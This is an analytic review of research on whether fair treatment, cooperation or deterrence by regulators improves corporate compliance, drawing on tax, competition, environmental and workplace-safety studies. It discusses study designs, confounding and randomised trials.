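Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues (2022), in *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance*, came closest to measuring tax correctly paid. They surveyed tax managers at large Dutch firms about how fairly the tax authority treated them, how well the two sides worked together, how open the firm was and how good its internal controls were. The authority then audited the firms for the study, and 169 firms had complete data from both the survey and the audit.

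Tax authorities usually audit firms they suspect, so their ordinary audit results are unrepresentative. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing firms without regard to suspicion. An outside agency ran the survey, so managers knew that the authority couldn't link their answers to them. Three of the four researchers worked for the tax authority, which had an interest in the result, but they reported several findings that it can't have welcomed.

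After the audits, about 59% of firms had to correct their corporate income tax, by an average of €1.8 million in taxable income, and 57% had to correct their value added tax (VAT), by an average of about €70,000 in tax. The table gives standardised estimates of how each factor was related to these corrections after allowing for the others. A negative estimate means fewer or smaller corrections, and so better compliance. Asterisks mark the results that Siglé and colleagues treated as statistically significant.

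| Factor | Income tax: amount | Income tax: number | VAT: amount | VAT: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better working relationship | −.27* | −.29* | .13 | .05 |
| Fairer treatment, as the firm saw it | .29* | .27* | −.05 | .07 |
| Better internal tax controls | −.02 | −.16* | −.11 | −.22* |
| Membership of horizontal monitoring | −.12 | −.05 | −.07 | −.08 |

Firms with a better working relationship with the tax authority made fewer and smaller errors in their income tax but not in their VAT. Siglé and colleagues sensibly attribute the difference to who handles each tax. Senior managers deal with the tax authority and also decide how to handle income tax, while staff who never meet a tax official run the automated systems that process VAT. The managers' goodwill therefore has little effect on VAT errors. If this explanation is right, partnership helps most where compliance depends on managers'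 judgment.

The fairness result fits poorly with the procedural justice account. Firms that felt more fairly treated had much better relationships with the authority (.62), and better relationships went with smaller income tax corrections (−.27), an indirect effect of about −.17. But among firms with equally good relationships, those that felt more fairly treated had larger corrections. This direct effect (+.29) more than offsets the indirect one, and Siglé and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it. The unadjusted correlation between perceived fairness and the amount of the corrections was .09, too small to distinguish from zero, so firms in this sample that felt fairly treated did not pay their income tax more accurately.

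One possible reason is that some managers rated the authority as fair because it had never challenged their more aggressive tax positions, which the special audits then uncovered. The study can't show whether this happened, but the asbestos mine at Baryulgil had excellent relations with its inspectors for much the same reason.

The evidence that a good working relationship helps is also weaker than it looks in the table. The relationship's unadjusted correlation with the amount of the corrections was only −.05, so the benefit appears mainly when comparing firms that felt equally fairly treated. Siglé and colleagues used a one-sided test for this link because they had predicted its direction. Under the stricter two-sided test they used for fairness, the result for the amount would narrowly miss significance, but the result for the number of corrections would still be significant.

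Timing is also a problem. The audited returns were mostly for 2012 and 2013, and managers probably gave their opinions after much of the conduct had happened. A firm with nothing to hide may find it easy to get on with tax officials, in which case good compliance produces the good relationship.

Internal controls, which companies offer as their part of the arrangement, were associated with fewer errors but not with smaller total amounts. This is probably because controls catch honest mistakes, whereas large corrections more often result from deliberate decisions that managers make outside the normal routine. Siglé and colleagues also mention the possibility that good controls help a firm hide deliberate underpayment from auditors.

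### Who joins, and why it matters

Of the 169 firms, 47 were in horizontal monitoring, and membership had no significant link with any of the four measures. Siglé and colleagues suggest that the estimates for relationship and controls may already include the benefits of membership, since members scored higher on both. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations between membership and errors were also small before any adjustment, ranging from −.03 to −.12. With so few members, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

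Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to join and authorities choose whether to accept them. Suppose 40 careful firms each have a 10% chance of a serious error and 60 aggressive firms each have a 50% chance. A programme that changes nobody's behaviour attracts 30 of the careful firms and 10 of the aggressive ones. On average, 8 of its 40 members (20%) will make a serious error, compared with 26 of the 60 firms outside (43%). The members' error rate is about half that of the other firms only because careful firms were more likely to join.

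In the American programme, the IRS picked its first 17 companies partly because they had a good working relationship with the agency, no aggressive tax positions and no major litigation. A later comparison between members and other large companies would therefore mostly reflect differences that existed before the programme began.

Dutch membership is more open. The authority assumes by default that any large business could take part, though it adjusts its treatment to the firm's attitude to compliance. *Cooperative compliance programmes* (De Jonge, Siglé and colleagues, 2021) compared participants with non-participants using surveys from 2014 to 2018 (394 responses). Larger organisations were more likely to join, but the two groups otherwise differed little in organisational characteristics. This is mildly reassuring, though two companies of the same size and type can have very different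 attitudes to tax.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Siglé and colleagues cite research showing that companies join largely to reduce uncertainty about their tax. Companies with the most complicated affairs therefore have the most to gain, and they would probably make more errors than other firms even if the programme helped them. The Dutch audit study controlled for size, complexity, stock market listing and foreign operations, but not for how well each firm had complied before it joined.

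Siglé concluded in his doctoral research that cooperative programmes increase tax certainty and reduce aggressive tax practices, according to his university (Nyenrode, 2019). The audits give much less support to the second claim. Schipp (2024), in a working paper, notes that such programmes don't always seem to improve compliance and investigates whether complicated tax systems make them less effective.

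The IRS has meanwhile kept its programme going and is accepting applications for 2027 until 30 October 2026. Its page for applicants, *Compliance Assurance Process*, lists better compliance and more accurate returns among the benefits but gives no figures for either. The IRS (2025) revised its manual to add requirements to one phase of the programme and to give late paperwork as an example of a failure under the termination rules. Those changes make membership more demanding, which could improve members' conduct or just put off less careful companies. To find out, the IRS could choose at random among equally suitable applicants and later audit both those it accepted and those it turned down, much as researchers have randomised the letters that tax offices send to firms.

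## What do business surveys in competition and environmental law show?

A competition regulator has much less contact with firms than a tax office does. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces laws against price fixing and misleading advertising, mostly waits for complaints, and it must ask a judge to impose fines. Parker and Nielsen (2006) quote a commissioner's figures for 2003–04 in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* The ACCC received 48,724 complaints and inquiries that year, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Few firms therefore know from experience how fairly it behaves, and many managers must rely on the news or their lawyers.

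Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases as widely as he could. He thought that firms needed to fear the ACCC and that publicity would win it public support, which would protect it from business lobbying. Business leaders accused him of trial by media, and a chief executive quoted in *What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC* (Parker and Nielsen, 2007) said that his use of the media "smacks of the Gestapo". Fels was relying on deterrence theory, and his critics on something close to procedural justice. Parker and Nielsen tested both by asking large firms what they thought of the ACCC and how they managed compliance.

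### Tough, fair or both

Parker and Nielsen posted a questionnaire to 2,321 large Australian businesses soon after Fels retired and received 999 usable replies, a response rate of 43%. Most replies came from senior people, such as chief executives, company secretaries and in-house lawyers.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, measured five opinions of the ACCC, each as an average of several ratings from 1 to 5. They then used cluster analysis, which puts respondents with similar answers together, to sort 898 of the firms into three groups. The table gives each group's average scores and a paraphrase of one statement from each scale.

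| Opinion of the ACCC | Example of a statement | Saw it as threatening (46%) | Saw it as unthreatening (35%) | Saw it as professional (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and severe enforcement | It would probably catch us | 3.49 | 2.57 | 3.52 |
| Strategic sophistication | It focuses on the most important problems | 3.02 | 3.19 | 4.01 |
| Justice | It listens to companies | 2.80 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
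| Accommodation | It helps firms understand their obligations | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| Lack of dogmatism | It will change its mind about a firm | 2.45 | 2.77 | 2.75 |

The justice scale comes closest to measuring perceived fairness. Most of its nine statements were about procedure, such as whether the ACCC based its decisions on facts, though one was about whether organisations got what they deserved.

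Firms that saw the ACCC as threatening and firms that saw it as professional rated it about equally tough, but their ratings of its justice differed by more than a point. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of what fairness adds to toughness. It doesn't isolate the effect of fairness, because the groups also differed by about a point on strategic sophistication.

Parker and Nielsen measured how firms managed compliance, not whether they broke the law. They used 13 statements about the firm's practices, such as whether managers quickly passed on compliance problems to someone who could act. They also measured three attitudes: a sense of duty to obey, a liking for loopholes (which they called game-playing) and a wish to stand up to the ACCC.

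Firms that saw the ACCC as unthreatening managed compliance less well than those that saw it as threatening. The difference was roughly a third of a point on the five-point scale, or a fifth of a point after Parker and Nielsen controlled for size, resources, management planning and previous contact with the ACCC. The firms that saw the ACCC as unthreatening also thought it fairer, but their attitudes were no better.

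Firms that saw the ACCC as professional felt more duty to obey and less wish to resist than those that saw it as threatening, by roughly a fifth to a quarter of a point before any adjustment. But the firms that saw it as professional did not manage compliance significantly better. Parker and Nielsen conclude that a regulator improves both attitudes and compliance management when firms see it as strong and fair. Their figures support this for attitudes. For management, they show only that firms did better if they thought the ACCC was tough, whether or not they also thought it was fair.

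### Which opinions mattered?

Parker and Nielsen also tested the five opinions separately. These are the standardised estimates after the same adjustments. Asterisks mark statistical significance.

| Opinion of the ACCC | Compliance management | Duty to obey | Game-playing | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and severe enforcement | .23* | .15* | −.10* | −.01 |
| Strategic sophistication | .05 | .22* | .04 | −.17* |
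| Justice | .02 | .01 | −.08 | −.12* |
| Accommodation | .08* | .03 | −.04 | .09* |
| Lack of dogmatism | −.07* | −.09* | −.02 | .07* |

The findings on justice give little support to the procedural justice account. Firms that thought the ACCC was more just were less inclined to resist it, but they felt no greater duty to obey the law and did not manage compliance any better. The best predictor of a sense of duty was how strategically sophisticated firms thought the ACCC was, including whether they thought it benefited the economy and understood business. Managers may care more about whether a regulator is doing something worthwhile than about how it treats people.

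But the estimate for justice could be too low. A manager who approves of the ACCC will probably rate it highly on both justice and sophistication, so some of the effect of justice may be attributed to sophistication. The attitude measures were also poor. Game-playing and resistance were each measured with only two statements, and the answers to each pair were only weakly correlated (reliabilities of .28 and .27, where researchers usually want at least .70).

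Fear of enforcement predicted better compliance management and a stronger sense of duty. Tyler and Mentovich's argument that threats crowd out willingness to comply would predict a weaker sense of duty. But the survey can't show that fear came first, because a firm with a good compliance department probably has lawyers who tell managers what the ACCC can do to them. University of Melbourne's *Related Projects*, a summary of the survey's findings, reports that firms that learned about the law from lawyers felt more deterred, while those that learned from the media felt more committed to complying.

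The survey also relied on firms' descriptions of themselves. Firms agreed most strongly that their board rarely ignored compliance advice (4.21 out of 5) and least strongly that they invested a lot of time and money in compliance training (2.94). In their 2006 article, Parker and Nielsen called the firms' compliance systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted" on the whole, though enforcement action by the ACCC improved them. A lawyer told them that clients didn't want to spend much on compliance. A firm's resources predicted its compliance management better than any of its opinions about the ACCC did.

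### Did the regulator respond to what firms did?

A firm can think a regulator is fair in general without having seen how it reacts to cooperation or defiance. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) measured how firms perceived the agency's reactions and counter-reactions over the course of an investigation, and compared those perceptions with two versions of responsive regulation.

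The enforcement pyramid is based on tit for tat. A second idea comes from restorative justice, in which the offender and those affected discuss the harm and how to repair it. An agency that used only tit for tat might raise and lower its demands at the right moments without ever discussing why the conduct was wrong.

Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but detected no effect on behaviour.

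Considerate treatment seems to have changed how managers felt but not what their firms did, which fits poorly with the theory that fairness produces legitimacy and legitimacy produces compliance. Attitudes may take longer to affect a large company's routines, or those routines may depend mainly on budgets and lawyers. *The Fels Effect* has a similar pattern, with toughness linked to management and a broadly favourable view of the regulator linked to attitudes. However, both studies belong to the same research project on the ACCC, so they aren't independent confirmations.

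Tit for tat may be scarce partly because of how firms see enforcement. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that firms tended to perceive inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. An inspector may think he has returned to milder enforcement when the firm hasn't noticed any change.

### The compliance trap

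Some of the hostility to the ACCC was about the law itself. Cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices, share out customers or rig bids, can be very profitable. If a cartel earns a firm $30 million and has a 10% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $300 million to deter the firm. A fine that large might bankrupt it, a problem legal scholars call the deterrence trap.

A regulator can add moral pressure to fines by telling managers that price fixing is wrong, publicising what they did and asking for an apology. A smaller fine may then be enough to deter them, because they are ashamed of the offence as well as afraid of the fine. Parker (2006), in *The "Compliance" Trap*, argues from the ACCC's cartel cases that this can work, but only if there is political support for treating the law as morally serious.

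Without that support, managers see the moral pressure as unfair or stigmatising, and Parker expects them to comply less in the long run. Big businesses also lobby politicians to weaken the regulator. Most regulators will then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly, which doesn't deter anyone. An agency can follow procedure scrupulously and still fall into this "compliance trap", because managers resent being called wrongdoers for something they consider normal.

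*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) offers a related hypothesis, that tit for tat is more likely to succeed if the regulator can bring law and morality closer together. If so, an agency may be able to build some of the support it needs.

### Australia's cartel law as a test

Collusion used to be respectable in Australia. Between 1967 and 1974, a confidential government register recorded 14,480 agreements between firms to restrict competition, according to the University of Melbourne. Business people called such arrangements "orderly marketing".

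At first, events went much as Parker's argument would predict. Fels's publicity provoked a campaign by big companies, and the government responded by commissioning a review of the law and how the ACCC had enforced it. His successor, Graeme Samuel, promised to keep a low profile, and by 2004 the press was reporting that the ACCC had become less tough.

But the same review accepted the ACCC's proposal to make serious cartel conduct a crime. According to *Report on Interviews with Civil Respondents in Cartel Cases* (Parker, Haines and colleagues, 2011), the proposal stalled until November 2007, when a court imposed record penalties on the packaging company Visy, and Visy's billionaire chairman, Richard Pratt, publicly apologised. This revived the debate, and in 2009, with support from both main parties, parliament passed a law allowing prison sentences of up to ten years.

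In this case, a severe and very public penalty helped to strengthen the law. This is evidence against any version of the argument in which a regulator can't escape the trap. It is less clear how much the Visy case contributed, because a new government had just taken office and the United States was leading an international campaign for criminal penalties.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed 19 business people who had faced cartel proceedings and six in-house lawyers who had handled them. Senior people from large companies expected a hard fight with the ACCC and mostly accepted that cartels should be a crime. This was easy for them to accept, since they blamed the offences on rogue employees. People from small businesses generally said they hadn't known they were breaking the law and had just been trying to survive. They were surprised by harsh treatment and much less willing to accept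 criminal penalties. By then, the moral disagreement behind the trap seems to have been stronger among small firms than among the large ones that had campaigned against Fels.

The interviews also cast some doubt on the link between unfairness and later non-compliance. Some interviewees had serious complaints about the ACCC's fairness, yet many had become extremely careful to avoid anything that could look like a cartel. For most, the stress and cost of the investigation had been worse than the penalty. These are the recollections of a small number of people who had good reason to present themselves as reformed, but they show that a manager can resent a regulator and still take care to avoid another investigation.

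Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, reports that the average penalty per cartel between 2007 and 2017 was less than 10% of the maximum, although parliament had twice adjusted the maximum to encourage higher penalties. This leniency came from judges, so the regulator's fear of conflict can't fully explain soft enforcement.

### Fairness between competitors

Environmental researchers have also found that fear is only one of several reasons to comply. In 2001 the political scientists Søren Winter and Peter May published a study of why Danish farmers follow environmental rules, such as those on storing and spreading manure. They compared calculated motives (the costs and risks of breaking a rule), normative motives (a sense of duty) and social motives (the wish for approval from people such as inspectors and other farmers). Duty and approval mattered about as much as calculation,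 and farmers' knowledge of the rules was also very important. Parker and Nielsen note that most studies in this area, including earlier work by May and Winter on Danish farms, find that a mixture of cooperation and deterrence works best.

None of these motives quite covers a firm's concern about its rivals. Two tanneries might share a river, where one spends $200,000 a year treating its waste water and the other dumps its waste untreated and charges less. An inspector who is polite to the first tannery's owner, listens to her and measures accurately has treated her with complete procedural fairness, but she may still feel cheated if he never acts against the other tannery.

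Fairness between competitors means that a regulator holds rival firms to the same rules. It is related to the consistency facet of procedural justice, but the firm is judging how the regulator treats someone else. When a competitor breaks the law, a firm that complies needs the regulator to enforce the law against that competitor. Treating the compliant firm more politely or giving it a longer hearing won't solve this problem.

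In 2005 Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan reported a survey of 233 American firms. They asked managers whether they had heard of a "signal case", in which a company in their own industry had received a severe environmental penalty. Only 42% could identify the signal case, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm. Hearing of such cases had led 63% to do something about their own compliance.

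Thornton and colleagues explained the 63% by concluding that news of a penalty reminded managers to check that their own systems were working. It also reassured them that they weren't foolish to spend money on compliance while others cheated. Chester Bowles had guessed much the same about wartime price controls. Under deterrence theory, managers would have acted because they thought they might be next, but Thornton and colleagues concluded that this was usually not the reason, because most of the firms were already complying.

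Parker and Nielsen list the study as evidence that deterrence fails. It does count against the idea that firms comply mainly out of fear, but the penalties still reassured firms that were already complying. If regulators stopped punishing anyone, an honest tannery would lose that reassurance and might eventually stop treating its waste. The 63% figure should be read cautiously, because managers were reporting their own good conduct and might have made some of the checks anyway.

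Reassurance might also explain why Australian firms that expected tougher enforcement felt a stronger duty to obey, since a duty is easier to accept when everyone else must meet it too. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen expected some firms' compliance to depend on whether the ACCC acted against others, but they did not test this. Their 2007 analysis of the survey included a closely related scale for bias in the ACCC's choice of targets, but this scale is not among the five opinions in the later article.

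Inspectors' discretion under responsive regulation can make this kind of fairness harder to achieve. Mascini and Van Wijk found that Dutch food inspectors used different styles in comparable cases. Regulatory Frontlines' evidence review *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) warns of favouritism and uneven application of the law unless inspectors have training or written guidance. A firm that is fined while its rival gets advice may have no way of knowing that the rival cooperated and it did not.

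Publicity has a similar problem. One lawyer complained to Parker that the ACCC would sue a company over a minor infringement mainly to send a message to others. Such a company has reason to feel unfairly treated, especially if it had a compliance system. But its honest competitors may welcome the message, and they usually outnumber the defendants.

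## What do experiments and systematic reviews add?

Most of the studies described so far compared firms that felt fairly treated with firms that didn't, without assigning the treatment at random. Good compliance can lead to fair treatment as well as the other way round (reverse causation), because an inspector is naturally more pleasant at a factory where everything is in order. If the same manager reports both how fair the inspector was and how well the firm complies, a cheerful manager may give high marks to both (shared-source bias). Good management may also lead to both fair treatment and good compliance (confounding).

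Here is an invented example of confounding. Of 200 firms, 100 are well run and 100 are badly run. Regardless of how inspectors treat them, 80% of the well-run firms and 40% of the badly run ones comply. The well-run firms also answer letters and keep their records in order, so 80 of them feel fairly treated, compared with 30 of the badly run ones.

| | Felt fairly treated | Felt unfairly treated |
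|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms that comply | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Badly run firms that comply | 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| All firms that comply | 76 of 110 (69%) | 44 of 90 (49%) |

Fair treatment has no effect in this example, yet the compliance rate is 20 percentage points higher among firms that felt fairly treated. If a researcher knew which firms were well run and compared only firms with similar management, the gap would vanish. But good management is hard to measure. If the researcher misclassified a fifth of the well-run firms and a fifth of the others, a gap of 13 to 15 points would remain within each group. Statistical controls therefore often remove only part of the bias.

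Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If an agency sends its most patient inspectors to firms in trouble, patience will look useless or even harmful. Selection into tax programmes can also make the programmes look more or less effective than they are. Random assignment prevents these problems by putting roughly equal numbers of well-run firms in each group.

### Imaginary violations

Cohen and colleagues used a partial solution, the factorial survey, in which researchers write short stories about an imaginary firm, vary the details at random and ask people what they would do. The team bought a list of 7,292 Americans with environmental responsibilities at work and wrote to them in the winter of 2008–09. About 12% of those who could have received the letter (717 people) logged in to the survey, and the analysis used 1,465 of their answers to the stories.

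In three of the stories, a manager broke the law by ignoring a regulator's compliance order, ignoring the labelling rules for hazardous waste, or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway at three times the permitted level. In the other two, the manager did more than the law required by keeping emissions 40% below the limit or adding security around stores of toxic chemicals. Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same.

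Participants also rated general statements about the law and regulators, such as that regulators should give people an opportunity to defend their behaviour. These statements measure beliefs about how regulators *ought* to behave, which a manager can hold strongly even after dealing with an inspector who wouldn't listen. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they didn't ask about past dealings with the authorities. There was also little disagreement among participants, who rated the statement about voice about 8.5 out of 10 on average.

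Cohen and colleagues tested 38 links between these beliefs and the five kinds of conduct. Four were significant at the 5% level, where about two would be expected by chance alone. Respondents were less likely to ignore the compliance order if they thought that people should obey laws they disagree with, that people should obey laws they agree with, or that the government should leave blameless people alone. The fourth link was between belief in voice and adding security around chemicals.

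Cohen and colleagues suggest that fairness and legitimacy matter mainly when firms deal directly with an agency, such as over a compliance order or a security plan. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it was not among the original predictions. A simpler explanation for the compliance order result is that ignoring an order is open disobedience, so people who believe in obedience should be especially reluctant to do it.

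The researchers did randomise the plot of each story. Respondents were generally more willing to act as the manager did, whether the conduct was good or bad, when a supervisor had asked the manager to do it than when the manager was asking an employee to do it. So the experimental part of the study tests the influence of bosses, but not the effect of fair treatment by a regulator, which never varied.

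### A randomised chance to comment

A trial in Vietnam did randomise one facet of procedural justice. In 2014 the labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, tested whether the 1,200 firms in the trial complied more if asked for their opinion of the draft. They worked with a chamber of commerce that has close ties to the government.

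The chamber's staff visited every firm. At 388 firms they showed a video about the chamber's general work on draft regulations. Another 295 firms received the draft and a summary of 11 important clauses, and watched a video explaining them. The remaining 517 got all of this and then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it. Firms that comment on a rule also learn about it, so comparing the last two groups helps to separate the effect of commenting from the effect of the information.

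About 13 months later, chemical safety experts went back to the firms, offered free advice on the regulation and asked to see the factory. The experts didn't know what the study was testing. Of the 830 firms that agreed to this second visit, 38% answered the survey questions but wouldn't let the expert onto the factory floor.

Opinions of regulators had improved in all three groups, but more among firms that had been able to comment. The share of those firms agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose by about 24 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the other firms. Firms that had been able to comment were also 8 to 10 points more likely to let the expert in. On average, they complied with 40% of the clauses that applied to them, compared with 35% for firms that had only received the information and 36% for the first group.

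The better compliance can't be explained by firms getting the rule rewritten to suit them. About 72% of the firms invited to comment said nothing substantial enough to affect the regulation, and the estimated effect on compliance was larger when Malesky and Taussig left out the firms that gave substantial comments.

The compliance result is less secure than the result on access, though. Malesky and Taussig counted every firm that refused entry as complying with none of the clauses. The firms that the experts did inspect complied with 61% of the clauses on average. If this average was the same in every group, letting the experts into eight more firms in every hundred would raise a group's score by about 5 points (0.08 × 61), which is roughly the whole difference in compliance. The chance to comment may have made firms more willing to let an expert in without making their factories any safer.

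Malesky and Taussig checked how much the result depends on this assumption. The effect remains significant if the firms that refused entry complied with up to about 32% of the clauses, and it disappears if they complied with about 60%. They also limited the comparison to districts where more than 80% of firms let the expert in. Firms given the chance to comment scored about six points higher there, but with 207 firms the difference could easily be due to chance.

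Another difficulty is that the firms with a chance to comment also knew more. At the second visit, 58% of them had heard of the draft, compared with 45% of firms that had only received information about it. Malesky and Taussig sent some of the information-only firms an extra report on the regulation, but it made no detectable difference to access or compliance. This counts against learning as the explanation, but answering questions about each clause takes more thought than receiving a report. A future trial could ask the information group factual questions about the same clauses without inviting their opinions.

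The trial is still better evidence that being heard changes what firms do than any of the surveys, because all the firms faced the same regulation and official penalties. But nobody had accused the firms of anything, so the trial couldn't test whether a fair hearing matters most to firms that lose.

### Experiments on enforcement

Researchers have run larger experiments on inspections and penalties. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or firms' ability to stay in business.

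An inspection can affect safety in several ways at once. If an inspector finds a saw without a guard, the owner learns about the hazard, may have to pay a fine and probably takes the next visit more seriously. The trial shows that these effects together prevent injuries, but it can't show how much each one contributes or whether a more considerate inspector would have prevented more.

The effect of publicity is easier to isolate. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about firms it had penalised. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* puts the threshold at a fine of $40,000. A firm fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If neighbouring firms improve more after fines just above the threshold than after fines just below it, publicity is the likely reason.

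Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff in this way and found that other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as a single press release. In Thornton and colleagues' survey, managers said that news of other firms' penalties had prompted them to check their own compliance. Johnson's evidence is better because it doesn't depend on managers' descriptions of themselves. It also suggests a different explanation, that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, so a regulator can deter firms partly through people other than its inspectors.

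A press release involves no dialogue with the firms that read it, and publicly naming a company is close to what Braithwaite calls stigmatising shaming. The nursing-home panel suggests that stigma may make the offender comply less. Both findings could be right, since a press release might embitter the firm it names while improving compliance at many others.

Tax trials come closer to comparing a gentle approach with a tougher one. Boning, Guyton and colleagues report results for 12,172 American firms in the online appendix to *Heard it through the Grapevine*. Some firms received a "soft letter", some received a visit from a revenue officer, and the rest received neither. About 58% of the firms that received neither paid some tax in the first quarter afterwards. The letter raised this share by 3.4 percentage points and the visit raised it by 12.7, and both effects were statistically significant.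 The researchers wrote on VoxEU, an economics website, that both methods were cost-effective.

A visit is both more personal and more threatening than a letter. An owner may pay because an officer took the trouble to talk to him, or because he now expects the officer to come back. Even a visit that only provides information can put some pressure on the owner. *Tax compliance and information provision*, a field experiment with small firms, treats delivering a message in person as both a more personal form of contact and a way of applying social pressure.

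Other tax trials have tested threats more directly. *The $100 Million Nudge* (Holz, List and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of messages from the Dominican tax authority to more than 56,000 firms and 28,000 self-employed people. The messages highlighted either prison sentences for evasion or the public naming of evaders. They greatly increased compliance, mostly because taxpayers claimed fewer exemptions. Brockmeyer, Smith and colleagues found that messages to firms worked better if they mentioned that third parties had reported the firm's transactions.

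The Dominican messages made the sanctions (S in the deterrence formula) more vivid, and the third-party reports raised the perceived chance of detection (D). These trials show that expected sanctions can affect what firms pay, contrary to the impression from the nursing-home interviews, because the researchers changed what firms were told and then measured what they paid. The researchers did not vary how fairly officials treated the firms.

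### Sanctions, persuasion and mixtures

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question that meet its standards, and a meta-analysis averages their results. Reviews of business regulation cover far more studies than any one researcher could run. But most of those studies aren't experiments, and averaging confounded results doesn't remove the confounding.

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed research on whether laws, regulatory policies such as inspections, and punishments reduce corporate offending. They included a broad range of offences, from environmental violations to price fixing. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises the results for companies in a rating also titled *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. The average effect was not significant for laws (five studies), regulatory policy (18 studies) or punishment (10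 studies), and the website classes all three as ineffective.

That verdict is harsher than the evidence justifies. All of these studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared firms at a single point in time. Regulators tend to inspect and punish the worst firms most, so such studies may link enforcement with more offending even if enforcement reduces offending. The Californian trial avoided this problem and found a clear benefit.

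Two years later, the same team published a meta-analysis that also looked at combinations of measures. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) used 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the result varied with the type of study. Studies of several measures together showed a consistent reduction in offending by both companies and individuals. The team concluded that a mixture would probably work best, and thought that regular inspections combined with cooperation or education might have a substantial effect.

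A mixture of interventions isn't necessarily a pyramid, though this finding is often taken as support for responsive regulation, and Schell-Busey and colleagues draw the comparison themselves. An agency might train every firm and fine every offender without ever adjusting its response to how the firm behaves. A mixture may also work better just because it involves more enforcement. If training prevents 5 violations in every 100 and fines prevent another 5, the two together could prevent 10 without either making the other more effective. The pyramid rests on a stronger claim, that a sanction in reserve makes persuasion work better than it would alone.

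Assessments of the reviews also differ. 3ie, an organisation that assesses evaluation research, gives the less favourable review, Simpson and colleagues, a high confidence rating and Schell-Busey and colleagues a low one. Braithwaite, whose theory benefits from the result on mixtures, praised the later review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but called it a "tricky meta-analysis" and acknowledged limits in the underlying studies. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020), by three members of that review's team, sets out a plan for updating it.

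*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) graded the strength of the evidence on workplace safety instead of calculating an average. The review started with 11,947 publications and kept 43, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety* (2016). It counted both compliance and injuries as outcomes. The Institute for Work & Health reports that the review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

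This result doesn't show that persuasion fails, because an inspection can end without a penalty when the inspector persuaded the manager to fix something, overlooked a violation, or found nothing to fix. Workplaces that were already safe have little room to improve, so including them makes inspections without penalties look less effective. To test persuasion, researchers would need to compare firms with the same violations and vary whether the inspector fined them.

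The Cochrane review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* is more cautious even about penalties. It found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. The reviewers rated the evidence low to very low in quality and called for randomised trials. This caution seems right given how most of the studies were done, although it applies less to the study of Californian inspections than to most of the others.

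The evidence is therefore strongest for enforcement that firms can anticipate, such as inspections, publicity and credible messages about detection. Fines have rarely been tested separately from the inspections that lead to them, so we know less about sanctions alone than the deterrence literature might suggest. The soft letter and the Vietnamese trial show that mild persuasive measures can have modest effects, though the state could still punish firms later in both cases. Mixed approaches have the best average result, but the studies behind it are weaker. Jeroen van der Heijden's 2019 literature review did not settle whether responsive regulation works.

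### A trial of fair treatment

Research on the police shows how an experiment can separate the effect of fairness from the effect of sanctions. In *The effects of procedural injustice during police–citizen encounters*, Reisig, Mays and Telep (2017) had 594 people read about an imaginary traffic stop or noise complaint. They randomly varied whether the officer behaved unfairly and, independently, whether the person received a citation, so that they could compare the two effects. A randomised study of real traffic stops in Queensland, which Cohen and colleagues cite, found that fair procedures promoted compliance.

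A regulator could do something similar with firms due for inspection. Deliberately treating half of them badly would be wrong, so the regulator should compare its usual procedure with a fairer one. Under the fairer procedure, the inspector would explain the reason for the visit, ask for the manager's side before writing anything down, answer each point the manager raises and explain how to appeal. Both groups should get equally long visits and the same written information, so that extra attention or knowledge can't explain the result.

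Keeping sanctions constant is hard. If inspectors really listen, some managers will prove that a violation never happened and their fines will rightly be dropped, so the firms with a better hearing would also be punished less. But if nothing a manager says can change the result, the hearing is a sham. A reasonable compromise is to let every firm correct factual errors in writing, and to have an official who doesn't know which procedure the firm received set the fine from a fixed scale. The trial would then test how the inspector conducts the visit, while both groups would have the same chance of changing the result.

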